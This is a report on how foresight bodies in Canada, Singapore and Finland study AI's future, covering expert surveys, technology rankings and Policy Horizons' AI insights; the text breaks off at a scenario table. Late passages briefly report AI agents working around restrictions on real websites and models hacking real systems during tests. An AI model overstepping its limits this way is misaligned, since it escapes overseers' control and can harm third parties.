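# How government foresight bodies in Canada, Singapore and Finland study the future of AI

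## Three government foresight bodies and whom they advise

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several plausible futures to improve present decisions rather than to predict what will happen. Canada, Singapore and Finland each have a permanent public body that does this work. Policy Horizons Canada (Policy Horizons) is a centre inside the federal public service. The Centre for Strategic Futures (the Centre) is a think tank in the office of Singapore's prime minister, and the Committee for the Future (the Committee) is a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament. All three have studied artificial intelligence among many other subjects. Policy Horizons' *Policy Horizons work* page lists it as one of four current areas of work, alongside economic, social and governance futures.

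The three bodies write for different readers and follow different rules about what they may publish, which affects how much an outsider can learn from their work on AI.

### Scanning, weak signals and scenarios

Foresight usually starts with horizon scanning, a regular search for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that could matter to policy but may not grow. *The coolest government org you've never heard of* (Policy Options, 2017) describes one of Policy Horizons' weekly scanning meetings, which a journalist attended. Participants sent in their signals beforehand, mostly from the international press, and presented them briefly. The chief futurist, Peter Padbury, kept telling the group to take the ideas further.

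One signal that day was the oil company Shell's purchase of a firm that charges electric cars. The group considered its possible consequences, without claiming that any of them would happen. Petrol stations might close and leave towns with empty, contaminated lots. Charging takes longer than filling a tank, so a new kind of roadside shopping might develop around it. If roads themselves could charge cars, the charging stations might become unnecessary too.

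Foresight bodies use signals to build scenarios. A scenario describes one plausible future and is used to test plans and assumptions. A question in the same article helps show how a scenario differs from a forecast: will the transit systems that big cities were building in 2017 be obsolete once fleets of self-driving vehicles arrive?

Suppose a city is planning a rail line. A forecaster uses population growth, fares and current ridership to estimate that the line will carry 90,000 riders a day in 2040, give or take 15,000. Anyone can check the forecast in 2040 by counting the riders. A scenario writer describes a 2040 in which self-driving cars take most people door to door for the price of a bus ticket. The writer doesn't assign this a probability, but asks the planners what they would then wish they had done. They might wish they had signed a shorter operating contract or designed stations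 that the city could convert to other uses. If the scenario leads them to take an inexpensive precaution, it has been useful even if the cars never come.

Scenarios have the drawback of being very hard to prove wrong. Readers can still check whether a set of scenarios left out what actually happened, and whether its writers drew any practical conclusions from it. These are probably the fairest tests for foresight about AI, though they are looser than scoring a forecast.

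People also read scenarios as forecasts. Policy Horizons published one in which poverty drives Canadians in 2040 to hunt, fish and forage on public land, ignoring the rules. Policy Horizons wrote that this future was neither desired nor preferred, but that its research suggested it was plausible. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported the scenario as one of several "grim predictions" from the think tank.

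### Canada: a foresight centre inside an employment department

Policy Horizons began as the Policy Research Secretariat, a research unit that the federal government created in 1996 in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The government renamed it the Policy Research Initiative in 2000. According to School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of case studies for the UK government, Canada's most senior civil servant asked the unit in 2008 to train 150 new public servants in scanning and foresight. The project also involved many deputy ministers, the civil servants who run departments. In 2010 the unit changed from a conventional think tank to a foresight centre and took its present name.

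The centre's place in government has been less stable than its work. It moved from the Privy Council Office to what was then the human resources department, then back, and later to Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), the department for jobs and benefits, where it is now. Policy Options found in 2017 that many Ottawa officials had never heard of the centre or thought the government had closed it.

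Policy Horizons Canada (2024) describes its mandate as analysing the emerging policy landscape, holding conversations about the future, and teaching foresight across the federal public service. According to its *About Us* page, the centre reports through ESDC's deputy minister to the Minister of Employment, Workforce Development and Disability Inclusion. That title is out of date; by early 2026 the department's minister was Patty Hajdu, Minister of Jobs and Families.

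The same caution applies to the names on the centre's steering committee, but the list is still a reasonable guide to which parts of government are represented. ESDC's deputy minister and a deputy secretary to the cabinet co-chair it. Ten of the other 13 members come from departments and agencies, including Finance, Justice, Health, the innovation department and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The remaining three come from two universities and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

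The centre's budget is small. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, is the official source for the press figure of about C$3.8 million. It gives a core budget of C$3.78 million a year. In recent years the department had added C$1.5 million in temporary money, just over a quarter of the combined C$5.28 million, but officials warned that it could not keep doing so. Other organisations were transferring C$0.5 million to the centre that year, which would cover about a third of the loss if the temporary money ended.

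A later Western Standard report, drawing on the news service Blacklock's Reporter, described a 6% budget increase and transfers of C$150,000 from the Communications Security Establishment and C$65,000 from the federal council that funds social science. The transfers total C$215,000, which is close to 6% of C$3.8 million, so the increase seems to consist of contributions from organisations that wanted the work rather than new money from cabinet.

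The direct effect of the federal spending cuts on Policy Horizons is unknown. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) sets out department-wide reductions that grow from C$156.8 million in 2026–27 to C$780.5 million a year by 2028–29, with the loss of 5,313 positions and a further 98 executive posts. It does not mention Policy Horizons, and officials had yet to confirm some of the details. An indirect effect seems likely, because the department had been topping up the centre's budget and is now making cuts. A briefing that Employment and Social Development Canada (2026) prepared for a parliamentary hearing in April adds plans to use fewer outside consultants and to limit travel and conferences. These measures could constrain the centre, which, by Padbury's account, sometimes interviews 200 or 300 experts around the world for one study.

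No formal step requires federal officials to act on a Policy Horizons paper. The centre's studies circulate among senior policy committees, and departments can ask it to work on their own problems. The School of International Futures considers the Privy Council Office's seat on the steering committee the most important link, because that office can carry a finding into ordinary policy-making. The centre judges its influence by asking committee members and departmental users how much they value the work, and by tracking how much of it departments request. Both methods measure demand, but a department can value a study without changing anything because of it.

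### Singapore: a think tank beside the planners

Singapore's government foresight work began in the Ministry of Defence, which started experimenting with scenario planning in the late 1980s. In 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office to write scenarios for the whole of government, and in 2003 it renamed this the Strategic Policy Office to signal that scenarios should lead to strategy. The Centre for Strategic Futures was founded as a think tank within that office in 2009, according to its *Who We Are* page, or in 2010, according to the School of International Futures.

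The government added another unit because people with operational duties rarely have time for remote possibilities. The Centre for Strategic Futures was to look into likely blind spots, pursue open-ended long-term research and try out new methods. In a foreword to the Centre's tenth-anniversary volume, *Foresight*, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong wrote that its founding task included looking for "black swan" events, rare shocks that few people expect, while free of day-to-day responsibilities. Future Agenda's *The Government of Singapore* similarly says the Centre could take up strategic issues that nobody yet regarded as urgent.

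In July 2015 the Centre moved within the Prime Minister's Office, from the division that looks after the public service to the new Strategy Group. The head of the civil service leads the group, according to Strategy Group's *Who We Are* page, and its job is to identify priorities for the whole of government over the medium and long term. The Centre says the move connected it to the government's strategic planning cycle.

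Foresight and planning are now closely connected because one official, Charlene Han, is both Director of Futures and Director of Strategic Planning. Her planning team coordinates the choice of national priorities and aligns the ministries' work with them, and the Strategy Group tells job applicants that it influences how the government allocates resources. The Centre's findings can therefore quickly reach someone who can put them into a plan.

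The Centre moves findings along this route through its Emerging Strategic Issues process. Staff pick up weak signals, discuss them with the agencies concerned, then select those with the greatest strategic impact for deeper research. This work was ad hoc until 2016, when the Centre made it systematic. The Centre also writes research papers, hosts roundtables for officials, and runs foresight courses at the Civil Service College.

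Agencies can use its toolkit, Scenario Planning Plus, themselves. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes the toolkit as a cycle. Analysts make sense of raw information and develop several possible futures, including desirable ones. They work backwards from a desirable future to find the steps that would lead there, a method called backcasting. They then design strategies, watch for early signs that one of the futures is arriving, and repeat the cycle.

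The Centre's public profile lists a senior adviser, Peter Ho, who once led the civil service, and outside fellows including the historian Adam Tooze and the science-fiction writer Ken Liu. It gives no budget or headcount.

### Finland: members of parliament who answer the government

The Finnish Parliament created the Committee in 1993, during a deep economic crisis that pushed many institutions towards foresight. It began as a temporary body and became permanent in 2001, according to the School of International Futures. All 17 members are sitting members of parliament. The Committee's counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister, whereas an ordinary committee deals with a departmental minister.

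Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page describes the Committee's main task as drafting Parliament's reply to a government report on the country's long-term prospects and the Government's aims. The Government submits this report at least once each electoral term. The process is meant to let government and parliament discuss an issue before ministries have settled on a policy and started to defend it. The Committee also gives opinions to other committees, and it commissions studies on subjects it chooses, which have included a ranking of emerging technologies and, in 2025, a study of humanoid robots. It regards the power to set its own agenda as one of its main strengths.

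In the latest completed round, the Government submitted the first part of its current future report in 2025, an analysis of Finland's strategic environment with scenarios to 2045. It went to the Committee and many other committees, from finance to defence, according to the Parliament of Finland's committee report on it (2026). The minutes of a later meeting, Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 19/2026 vp* (2026), list opinions from seven committees alongside the Committee's draft reply. Ten of the 17 members answered the roll call that day, too few for a quorum. Foresight competes for members' time with their other committees and constituencies.

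Finland's Parliament adopted its reply, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045*, in 2026. Its first demand is that the Government keep producing two future reports per term but reverse their order, so that the broad analysis and the scenarios are ready about a year before an election, as a shared base of knowledge. Parliament presumably hopes that parties will then draw on the same analysis when they write their programmes.

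Another request came up in the plenary debate recorded in the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). The Committee agreed with experts who wanted a more systematic assessment of each scenario's probability and impact, to make foresight more useful in practical decisions. Foresight work usually leaves probabilities out, but the politicians have a point. Someone who has to choose which of two dangers to spend money on gets limited help from a document that describes both as plausible.

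The Committee works with a small staff. Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 3/2026 vp* (2026) lists two officials (a committee counsel and a permanent expert) and members from seven parties at a meeting in February 2026. The chair, Anna Kontula, belongs to the Left Alliance, an opposition party.

### Audience, secrecy and independence

A Policy Horizons paper has to be useful to officials in a dozen departments with quite different problems, so it probably contains more general implications than specific advice. The centre's rules also bar it from publishing commentary on the government's policy decisions. It can publish a scenario in which AI displaces large numbers of office workers, but it cannot add that the current employment insurance scheme would fail them and that ministers were wrong to leave it alone. Funding may be a subtler constraint, because a unit that relies on transfers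 from other departments has some reason to study what those departments want studied. The sums on record are small, though, and the steering committee would have a say in any case.

The main difficulty in assessing the Centre is secrecy. Much of its work consists of papers and conversations for officials, and its public volumes cover only some of the issues it finds through scanning. So if the Centre has published nothing on a development in AI, that is weak evidence that its staff missed it. Similarly, an outsider who reads a prescient essay from the Centre cannot tell how many poor ones went unpublished. The Centre's independence is also an open question, because its director runs the national planning system. That helps its analysts get a warning heard but makes it harder for them to argue that the plan itself rests on a mistake.

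The Committee is the freest of the three to criticise ministers. Its members choose their own subjects, an opposition politician can lead it, and Parliament can make formal demands of the Government in its reply. Its reports, minutes and debates are public, so outsiders can follow a recommendation from the hearing to the vote. But its members also have elections to win, and they have no ministry to carry out their recommendations. After Parliament votes on the reply, the Government decides what to do next.

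## Expert scoring: Canada's survey of disruptions and Finland's ranking of technologies

A government can choose which possible futures to prepare for by asking informed people to score each one and then ranking the results. Policy Horizons did this in 2024 with 35 disruptions, its word for events or circumstances that could change how society works and how people live. The Finnish Committee has commissioned rankings of 100 emerging technologies since 2013. AI has ranked high in both countries, but a high rank means something quite different in each.

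### How the Canadian survey worked

For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), analysts at Policy Horizons Canada first drew up a list of 35 disruptions, using a literature review, interviews with experts, conversations with policy makers, workshops with foresight practitioners and their own study of social change. They sorted the disruptions into five domains (society, economy, environment, health, and politics and geopolitics) and described each in the present tense, as if it had already happened.

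The list ranges from "Men are in crisis" to "World war breaks out". Only one item, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", is mainly about AI. No item describes AI replacing large numbers of workers, a surprising gap for a centre inside the employment department. The closest is "Downward social mobility is the norm", which mentions insecure work but not automation.

Around 500 people then took the survey. Policy Horizons Canada describes them as stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts from the federal government and beyond. It doesn't say how many belonged to each group, how it chose them or how many knew much about AI. "Expert scoring" is therefore a loose term for the result on any single item, since a specialist in antibiotic resistance would have had the same vote on AI as a specialist in machine learning.

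Respondents scored each disruption's likelihood and the impact it would have if it happened, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated when it could happen, on a scale from one year to ten or more. Finally, they imagined that each of seven disruptions selected by Policy Horizons had occurred, and for each chose two related disruptions that would then become more likely.

### Where AI ranked

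Policy Horizons combined the average scores for likelihood and impact to produce a top ten, but did not state the formula. It also published separate top tens for likelihood and for impact.

| Combined rank | Disruption | Expected in | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3 years | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 years | 2 | 2 |
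| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 years | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 years | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 years | 5 | outside top ten |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 years | 10 | outside top ten |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 years | outside top ten | 10 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 years | 6 | outside top ten |
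| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 years | outside top ten | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 years | outside top ten | 9 |

So respondents thought AI running wild was fairly likely, but they expected at least ten other disruptions to have a bigger impact.

The definition probably explains much of this. Policy Horizons Canada describes a future in which "AI develops rapidly and its usage becomes pervasive" while society fails to keep up and people don't widely understand where and how AI is used. The possible consequences include developers cutting corners, regulators falling behind, biased systems, infringements of privacy and copyright, and pressure on energy and water. The nearest thing to a loss of control is a remark that AI could exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether respondents had in mind this overly rapid spread of AI or the unstoppable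 machine that the title suggests. A disruption in which an AI system acts against its developers' instructions might well have scored higher for impact and lower for likelihood.

AI also matters more in the survey than its sixth place suggests, because the top-ranked disruption begins with a flood of human- and AI-generated content. Respondents expected people to lose the ability to tell what is true within three years but put pervasive AI six years away, which is hard to reconcile. Perhaps they took "runs wild" to mean something more dramatic than the written definition.

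Answers to the question about links showed close connections among six of the top ten disruptions: AI running wild, disabling cyberattacks, the loss of shared truth, failing democracies, overwhelmed emergency services and rule by billionaires. Policy Horizons Canada then makes the boldest claim in the report, that these connections make the probability of the disruptions "even greater."

Links between disruptions don't by themselves make each one more likely than its score. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of running wild and that disabling cyberattacks have a 40% chance of happening. If the chance of cyberattacks is 60% when AI runs wild, it must be 20% when AI doesn't, or the overall figure would no longer be 40%. The chance of both happening rises to 30%, from 20% if the two were unrelated. The links are therefore a good reason to worry about several disruptions at once, which Policy Horizons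 calls a perfect storm. They would make each disruption more likely than its score only if respondents had ignored the links when scoring. That's quite possible for people working through a list of 35, but the published results can't show it. The survey design also guaranteed some links, because respondents had to name two disruptions each time.

The rankings circulated more widely than these details. Canadian Government Executive (2025), a magazine for public-sector managers, reprinted both top-ten lists and picked out the four disruptions that appear on both. It also said that people's inability to tell what is true "can lead to" the unravelling of national unity, although Policy Horizons had warned that its links between disruptions did not imply cause and effect.

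### What an average hides

An example with invented scores shows what averages can hide. Ten people score two disruptions. In the first, chatbots answer most calls to government offices, and everyone gives it 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. In the second, an AI system takes down the national power grid and its developer can't stop it. Everyone gives this 5 for impact, but five people give it 5 for likelihood and expect it in two years, while the other five give it 1 and expect it in ten. On average, the grid failure gets 3 for likelihood and a date six years away.

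The two disruptions now tie, whether the analysts add the scores (8 each) or multiply them (15 each). A minister who sees only the ranking won't learn that half the group expects a national disaster within two years. Nobody in the group believes the average answer, which is that the disaster is moderately likely and six years away.

Now suppose the five worried people change their minds and everyone gives the grid failure 1 for likelihood. Its combined score falls to 6 by addition or 5 by multiplication. A nuisance with 3 for both likelihood and impact would score 6 or 9, tying with the grid failure by addition and outranking it by multiplication. But if the grid failure has a 2% chance of happening and would cost C$500 billion, its expected cost is C$10 billion. A nuisance with a 50% chance of costing C$1 billion has an expected cost of C$0.5 billion, a twentieth as much. An impact scale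 that stops at 5 can't be used to show a difference this large.

The actual results show signs of the same problem. World war ranked first for impact and civil war in the United States ranked fourth, but neither made the combined top ten. Policy Horizons didn't publish any measure of how much respondents disagreed, so readers can't tell whether AI's sixth place reflects broad agreement or a split.

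Averaging also pulls dates towards the middle. No disruption had an average date within the first two years, or at ten years or more, which is close to inevitable with such a scale. For the average to be two years, eight people must answer "one" for every person who answers "ten". An average of ten requires almost everyone to choose the last option. So the absence of early dates is very weak evidence that respondents expected no early shocks.

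Policy Horizons Canada recognised part of the problem. It notes that people sometimes treat high-impact events as improbable because they find them too difficult to imagine. Its analysts therefore named eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the survey gave them:

- antibiotics no longer work
- basic needs go unmet
- companies widely monetise biological data
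- civil war erupts in the United States
- immigrants do not choose Canada
- Indigenous peoples govern unceded territory
- infrastructure and property are uninsurable
- world war breaks out

Letting analysts overrule the average is a sensible remedy, and it brought both wars back into the selection. But none of the eight items they chose is an AI capability. The analysts chose only from the existing list, which had no item for AI systems that escape control or for AI that does most office work.

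### The Canadian dates in 2026

The average respondent expected AI to run wild in about 2030, counting from publication in 2024. As of December 2026, AI is developing rapidly and its use is pervasive, so the first half of the definition has come true about four years early. Whether society "cannot keep up" is a matter of judgement, because the definition sets no threshold.

Respondents expected people to be unable to tell what is true by 2027, a year from now. The threshold for this disruption is stricter, since knowing what is fake has to be "almost impossible". AI-generated content is everywhere, but a reader who takes some trouble can still establish most facts, so the date may turn out to be too early. If so, respondents expected this effect of AI too soon, even though they underestimated how fast AI would spread.

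The federal publications catalogue lists Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the horizon* (2024) as the first issue of an annual series, but as of June 2026 it listed no other issue. A second survey would show whether respondents have changed their minds. Policy Horizons has published separate papers on AI since the 2024 report.

### Finland's ranking of 100 technologies

The Finnish studies start with technologies and examine what each could change. Ville Vähämäki, a member of parliament who chaired the Committee's section on radical technologies, wanted a tool to rank new technologies by importance. The result was the Radical Technology Inquirer, a method the Committee has developed since 2012, according to a project page of the same name from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

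The first study came out in Finnish in 2013. Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2015), in *100 opportunities for Finland and the world*, its English edition, explain the scoring. Members of a Facebook group suggested sources on possible breakthroughs, and the three authors chose 100 technologies. They also defined 20 "value-producing networks", broad areas of life such as passenger transport, learning and health care. Four evaluators judged how much each technology could add to each network, on a scale that jumps from 5 points to 10 and then 20. The authors multiplied a technology's total points by a measure of readiness:

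readiness = 2 × maturity + scientific interest + development activity + Finnish know-how + Finnish market access

They concede that they chose the weights intuitively. For a global ranking, they set the two Finnish terms to zero.

None of the 100 titles in 2013 mentions AI or neural networks. In the global ranking, denser processors came first, open data and big data second, self-driving cars tenth, pattern recognition 25th, and automatic speech recognition and translation 29th. The description of big data lists machine learning as one of several statistical methods. Linturi and colleagues foresaw several uses of AI and the computing power it would need, but not that most of these uses would come to rely on one family of techniques. Splitting AI across several entries also kept its score down, because the formula gives higher scores to technologies that are useful in many networks.

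The researchers redesigned the method for the 2018 study. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, describe how it worked:

1. An online group of up to 2,600 people collected news of breakthroughs. The authors kept 1,600 links, which 213 people had suggested.
2. The authors sorted the links into 100 technologies and rated the maturity of each from 1 (a theoretical model shows that the principle could work) to 7 (competing products are on sale and demand is rising).
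3. For each of 20 networks, they described the system that dominates now and a possible challenger. In passenger transport, the challenger to the private car is a service of self-driving vehicles.
4. Two authors scored all 2,000 pairs of technology and network. Three points required a benefit of roughly €2–20 per person a year, or 1–10 hours of each person's time. Ten points required more than €200, or a weekly effect on at least one person in ten, and the technology had to be one way of making the challenger possible. It got 20 if the challenger couldn't exist without it.
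5. Experts reviewed the results in 12 workshops, and the same two authors settled the final scores.

The total score is the sum of the 20 impact scores multiplied by maturity. Four of the top ten technologies were forms or direct applications of AI.

| Rank in 2018 | Technology | Sum of impacts | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| 2 | Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
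| 4 | AI performing local work on a global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| 8 | Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 |

Neural networks ranked first by a wide margin. They scored 20 points in four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. In 2026 this looks like a very good judgement, and the choice of those four networks is more impressive than the first place, since deep learning was already well known in 2018. The category is also so broad that almost any later advance in AI would count in its favour.

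The formula favours technologies that matter in many areas over those that matter greatly in one. Linturi and colleagues give the example of cloud computing, which scored 399 without getting 20 points in any network. Curing and preventing dementia got 20 points for health care but only 132 overall. The researchers defend the formula by pointing to the internet of 1993, which was immature and not obviously essential to anything but would have scored a few points in almost every network. This reasoning works well for AI, but it would work badly for a technology that could do enormous damage in just one area.

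### Checking the Finnish rankings against events

In *Technological change 2013–2016*, Linturi (2016) followed up the first ranking. The 25 technologies with the highest scores had matured fastest on average, the next 25 second fastest, and so on down the list, although Linturi and colleagues admit to "some clear misses". This is better evidence than most foresight bodies can offer, but Linturi was checking his own work, only three years into a forecast that ran to 2030. The follow-up also measured whether technologies had matured, which is weak evidence of whether they had changed society in the expected way.

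Linturi and colleagues also compared the scores from 2013 and 2018 to see where change was speeding up. Passenger transport came first, with its total anticipated value up almost fivefold, and education came second to last, with a rise of about a quarter. But these are changes in the researchers' own scores, and the researchers had revised their method in between, so the comparison doesn't test the scores against actual events.

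The researchers had put neural networks at the top of their list, but they underestimated how soon AI would be able to help with their own work. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, they rejected suggestions to let AI do the scoring, saying it would be "weak in understanding social needs". Two years later the Committee launched a pilot that used generative AI to assess the effects of one technology, reported in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025). The full update, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), used AI to help with most steps of the method and covered 100 technologies and 20 networks up to 2045. Linturi and Höyssä worked on both the 2022 paper and the update.

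### Five hundred opinions or two scorers

The Canadian ranking is based on the averaged opinions of about 500 people. With a group that large, another 500 similar people would probably produce much the same list. The averages could still be wrong, because people who read the same news can share the same mistake.

The Finnish ranking depends much more on two people. Linturi and colleagues count this as a limitation, but argue that no expert knows all 20 networks, and that separate panels would struggle to make 5 points in logistics mean the same as 5 points in health care. One advantage is that readers can check the arithmetic and substitute their own scores. Someone who thinks the scorers exaggerated could cut all four of the 20s for neural networks to 10. The total would fall from 955 to 755, but neural networks would still rank first. Lowering their maturity from 5 to 4 as well would reduce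 the total to 604 and put them fifth. Readers can't do this with AI's sixth place in Canada, because Policy Horizons published neither the individual answers nor the reasons for them.

The Finnish scores don't separate benefits from harms. Ray guns, for example, got a point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic. The 20 points for neural networks under power structures don't show whether AI will make government more democratic or help someone seize control of it. The Canadian survey deals more directly with the conditions that officials would have to manage, such as citizens who no longer believe public health advice. But neither exercise gave a probability that AI would be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, so nobody can score either as a forecast of AI capabilities.

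## Scenarios and written insights on AI from Canada and Singapore

Foresight bodies use prose to describe how trouble with AI could start and which department would have to deal with it, which a ranking of people's worries can't show. Policy Horizons has published a series of short papers, which it calls insights, on possible developments in AI, and four scenarios that draw on them. Anyone can compare these with AI in December 2026. Singapore's Centre writes mainly for officials, so its work on AI is much harder to check.

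### How Policy Horizons builds an insight

Policy Horizons Canada's *The Future of Generative AI* (2023) came out about six months after ChatGPT and looked ahead to late 2027. Policy Horizons thanked seven outside experts by name, while some others chose to stay anonymous. Of the seven, five were at universities, one at the Brookings Institution and one at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. None of the seven worked for a company building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

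A larger project with other departments followed. Its first product, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI: Policy considerations* (February 2025), contains ten insights. To develop them, staff reviewed the literature, followed new developments, consulted analysts and decision makers inside government, and talked at length with AI experts. Each insight covers the situation today, possible futures, and implications.

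Insight 1, on the internet, shows how the parts connect. Today, advertising pays for free online services. In the future, people may send AI agents to collect information, and advertising works poorly on agents. Websites would then earn less, so the implications include paywalls, more product placement and sites that license their content to AI companies as training material. An official can follow this reasoning and reject any step. But Policy Horizons doesn't give probabilities for the steps or say which expert suggested what, so a reader can't tell whether an idea is a common view or one person's hunch.

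The other nine insights cover the use of AI by hostile groups, trust, bias, predictions of human behaviour, small models that run on phones, smart environments, privacy, children's data and personal relationships. The evidence in the insight on trust partly undercuts its title, "Lack of trust in AI could impede its adoption". According to surveys that Policy Horizons Canada cites, Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6% between 2018 and 2024, but the share of Canadians using it rose from 25% to 30% in about a year. People may well use a tool they distrust if it is convenient or their employer insists on it.

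By February 2026, Policy Horizons had brought the number of insights to twenty. The second ten include:

- **Insight 11**, *AI could delay the green transition* (2025). AI is increasing demand for energy and water, although Canada could gain from demand for greener data centres.
- **Insight 12**, *AI could become more reliable and transparent* (2025). Better reasoning could reduce factual errors, but it wouldn't cure bad data.
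- **Insight 13**, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance*. Agents could carry out tasks with many steps, day and night.
- **Insight 15**, *AI and neurotechnology* (2025). Devices that read or stimulate the nervous system could improve health but threaten privacy.
- **Insight 16**, *AI could accelerate the development and deployment of robots* (2025). Robots are moving out of factories as they become cheaper. One bathroom-cleaning robot rents for US$1,000 a month, or US$5.68 an hour for a 40-hour week, which is below the US federal minimum wage.

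Policy Horizons Canada's Insight 12, one of the easier ones to test, suggested that future systems might recognise when they lack the information to answer accurately. Only some systems now do this well. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

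The implications in insight 12 have held up better than its technical expectations, which gave a large role to hybrids of neural networks and rule-based systems. Policy Horizons Canada warned that as AI improves, organisations will check it less, and the remaining errors will be harder to spot. This matters for any department that plans to relax its checks once a system's error rate falls.

### Insight 2: AI in the hands of non-state actors

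Insight 2 is the only one of the first ten that is mainly about security. Policy Horizons Canada argues that attacks are becoming cheaper and require less skill. Openly available models are almost as capable as the best closed ones, and a general-purpose model is as useful for harm as for anything else. Groups that ignore the law may also adopt AI faster than governments can. States could therefore lose advantages they have long taken for granted, such as surveillance. It gives the examples of a group using public data to track and predict police or troop movements, and of large numbers of cheap drones overwhelming air defences.

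The section on the situation today names GPT-4 Turbo as the model then considered most powerful. OpenAI had released it in November 2023, and by February 2025 had also released GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. A report about what lay "beyond the horizon" therefore started from a description of AI that was more than a year out of date. Drafting, approval and translation probably explain the delay. It would hardly matter in a paper on population ageing, but in this one it meant that the analysis missed the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

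The direction of the argument was still right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported the clearest evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack because the models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the result went far beyond the example in insight 2, in which AI helps someone with limited programming skills write malicious software.

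The developer of these closed models can refuse or monitor users. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind. If the gap stays that size, models with similar abilities could be available for download during 2027, which is the risk described in insight 2.

Policy Horizons Canada also suggested that private AI firms could become the main players in cybersecurity and intelligence, including in areas that people think of as the state's. This looks like the paper's best prediction. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography now in use. The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, so two private firms were deciding who could see knowledge that an intelligence agency would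 once have expected to hold alone.

But insight 2 sorts threats by who is using the AI, and some 2026 incidents don't fit. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No state, criminal or terrorist chose those targets. A security agency that used insight 2 as its checklist would have prepared for people misusing AI and overlooked accidents of this kind.

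### Insight 13: AI agents as personal assistants

Policy Horizons Canada defines an AI agent as a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and, if necessary, sets itself subtasks to achieve it. Older assistants such as Siri can use another company's app only if that company has built a connection for them. An agent can use an app through its screen, as a person does, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Someone could ask for a ride home and a pizza in one sentence, and the agent would open both apps and place both orders.

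Several of the implications follow from this way of working. Agents could make rival products work together against their makers' wishes, which might increase competition. Websites would struggle to confirm that a visitor is human. Advertisers might target agents instead of people. Criminals could hide behind a chain of "shell agents", much as they use shell companies now.

The paper ends with a short story about Anju, an office worker whose assistant, Artemis, has answered five routine emails since she logged off. Anju feels vaguely guilty about how easy her job has become and makes a note to talk to Artemis about it. The story is more insightful than most of the paper's bullet points because it shows a person starting to depend on the assistant for something it wasn't bought to do.

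Policy Horizons also relied on evidence that was already getting old. Its researchers last opened several of the web pages they cite on 22 August 2024, and the newest article in the notes dates from May 2024. Their scenarios range from agents that book dinners and manage calendars to one that runs a whole business while its owner collects the profits. As of December 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

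Insight 13 singles out salespeople, brokers, caseworkers and assistants, but not programmers. In a 2023 brief, Policy Horizons Canada had written that generative AI might partly or fully automate many coding tasks, leading to lower wages and layoffs. It also listed software developers among the workers whom AI would probably help rather than replace within five years. The two statements are compatible because developers do more than write code, but the warning about technology jobs is clearer in the 2023 brief than in the newer paper.

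Policy Horizons Canada anticipated that agents would act without permission. Its examples are mostly misunderstandings, such as an agent ordering something nobody wanted, or sending for bandages when the user needs an ambulance. Anthropic described a different problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

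This difference matters for policy. Developers can reduce misunderstandings by building agents that interpret requests better, but an agent that gets around obstacles to finish its task may cause more trouble as it improves, because it will find more ways around them.

### Four scenarios for an AI-enabled world

In February 2026, Policy Horizons Canada published *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World*, which condenses the twenty insights into four scenarios and illustrates them with comics, very short stories and mock documents.

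| Scenario | What life is like | One possible implication |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | AI systems constantly make decisions about people, and many have accepted the end of privacy | Privacy becomes a subscription that many people can't afford |
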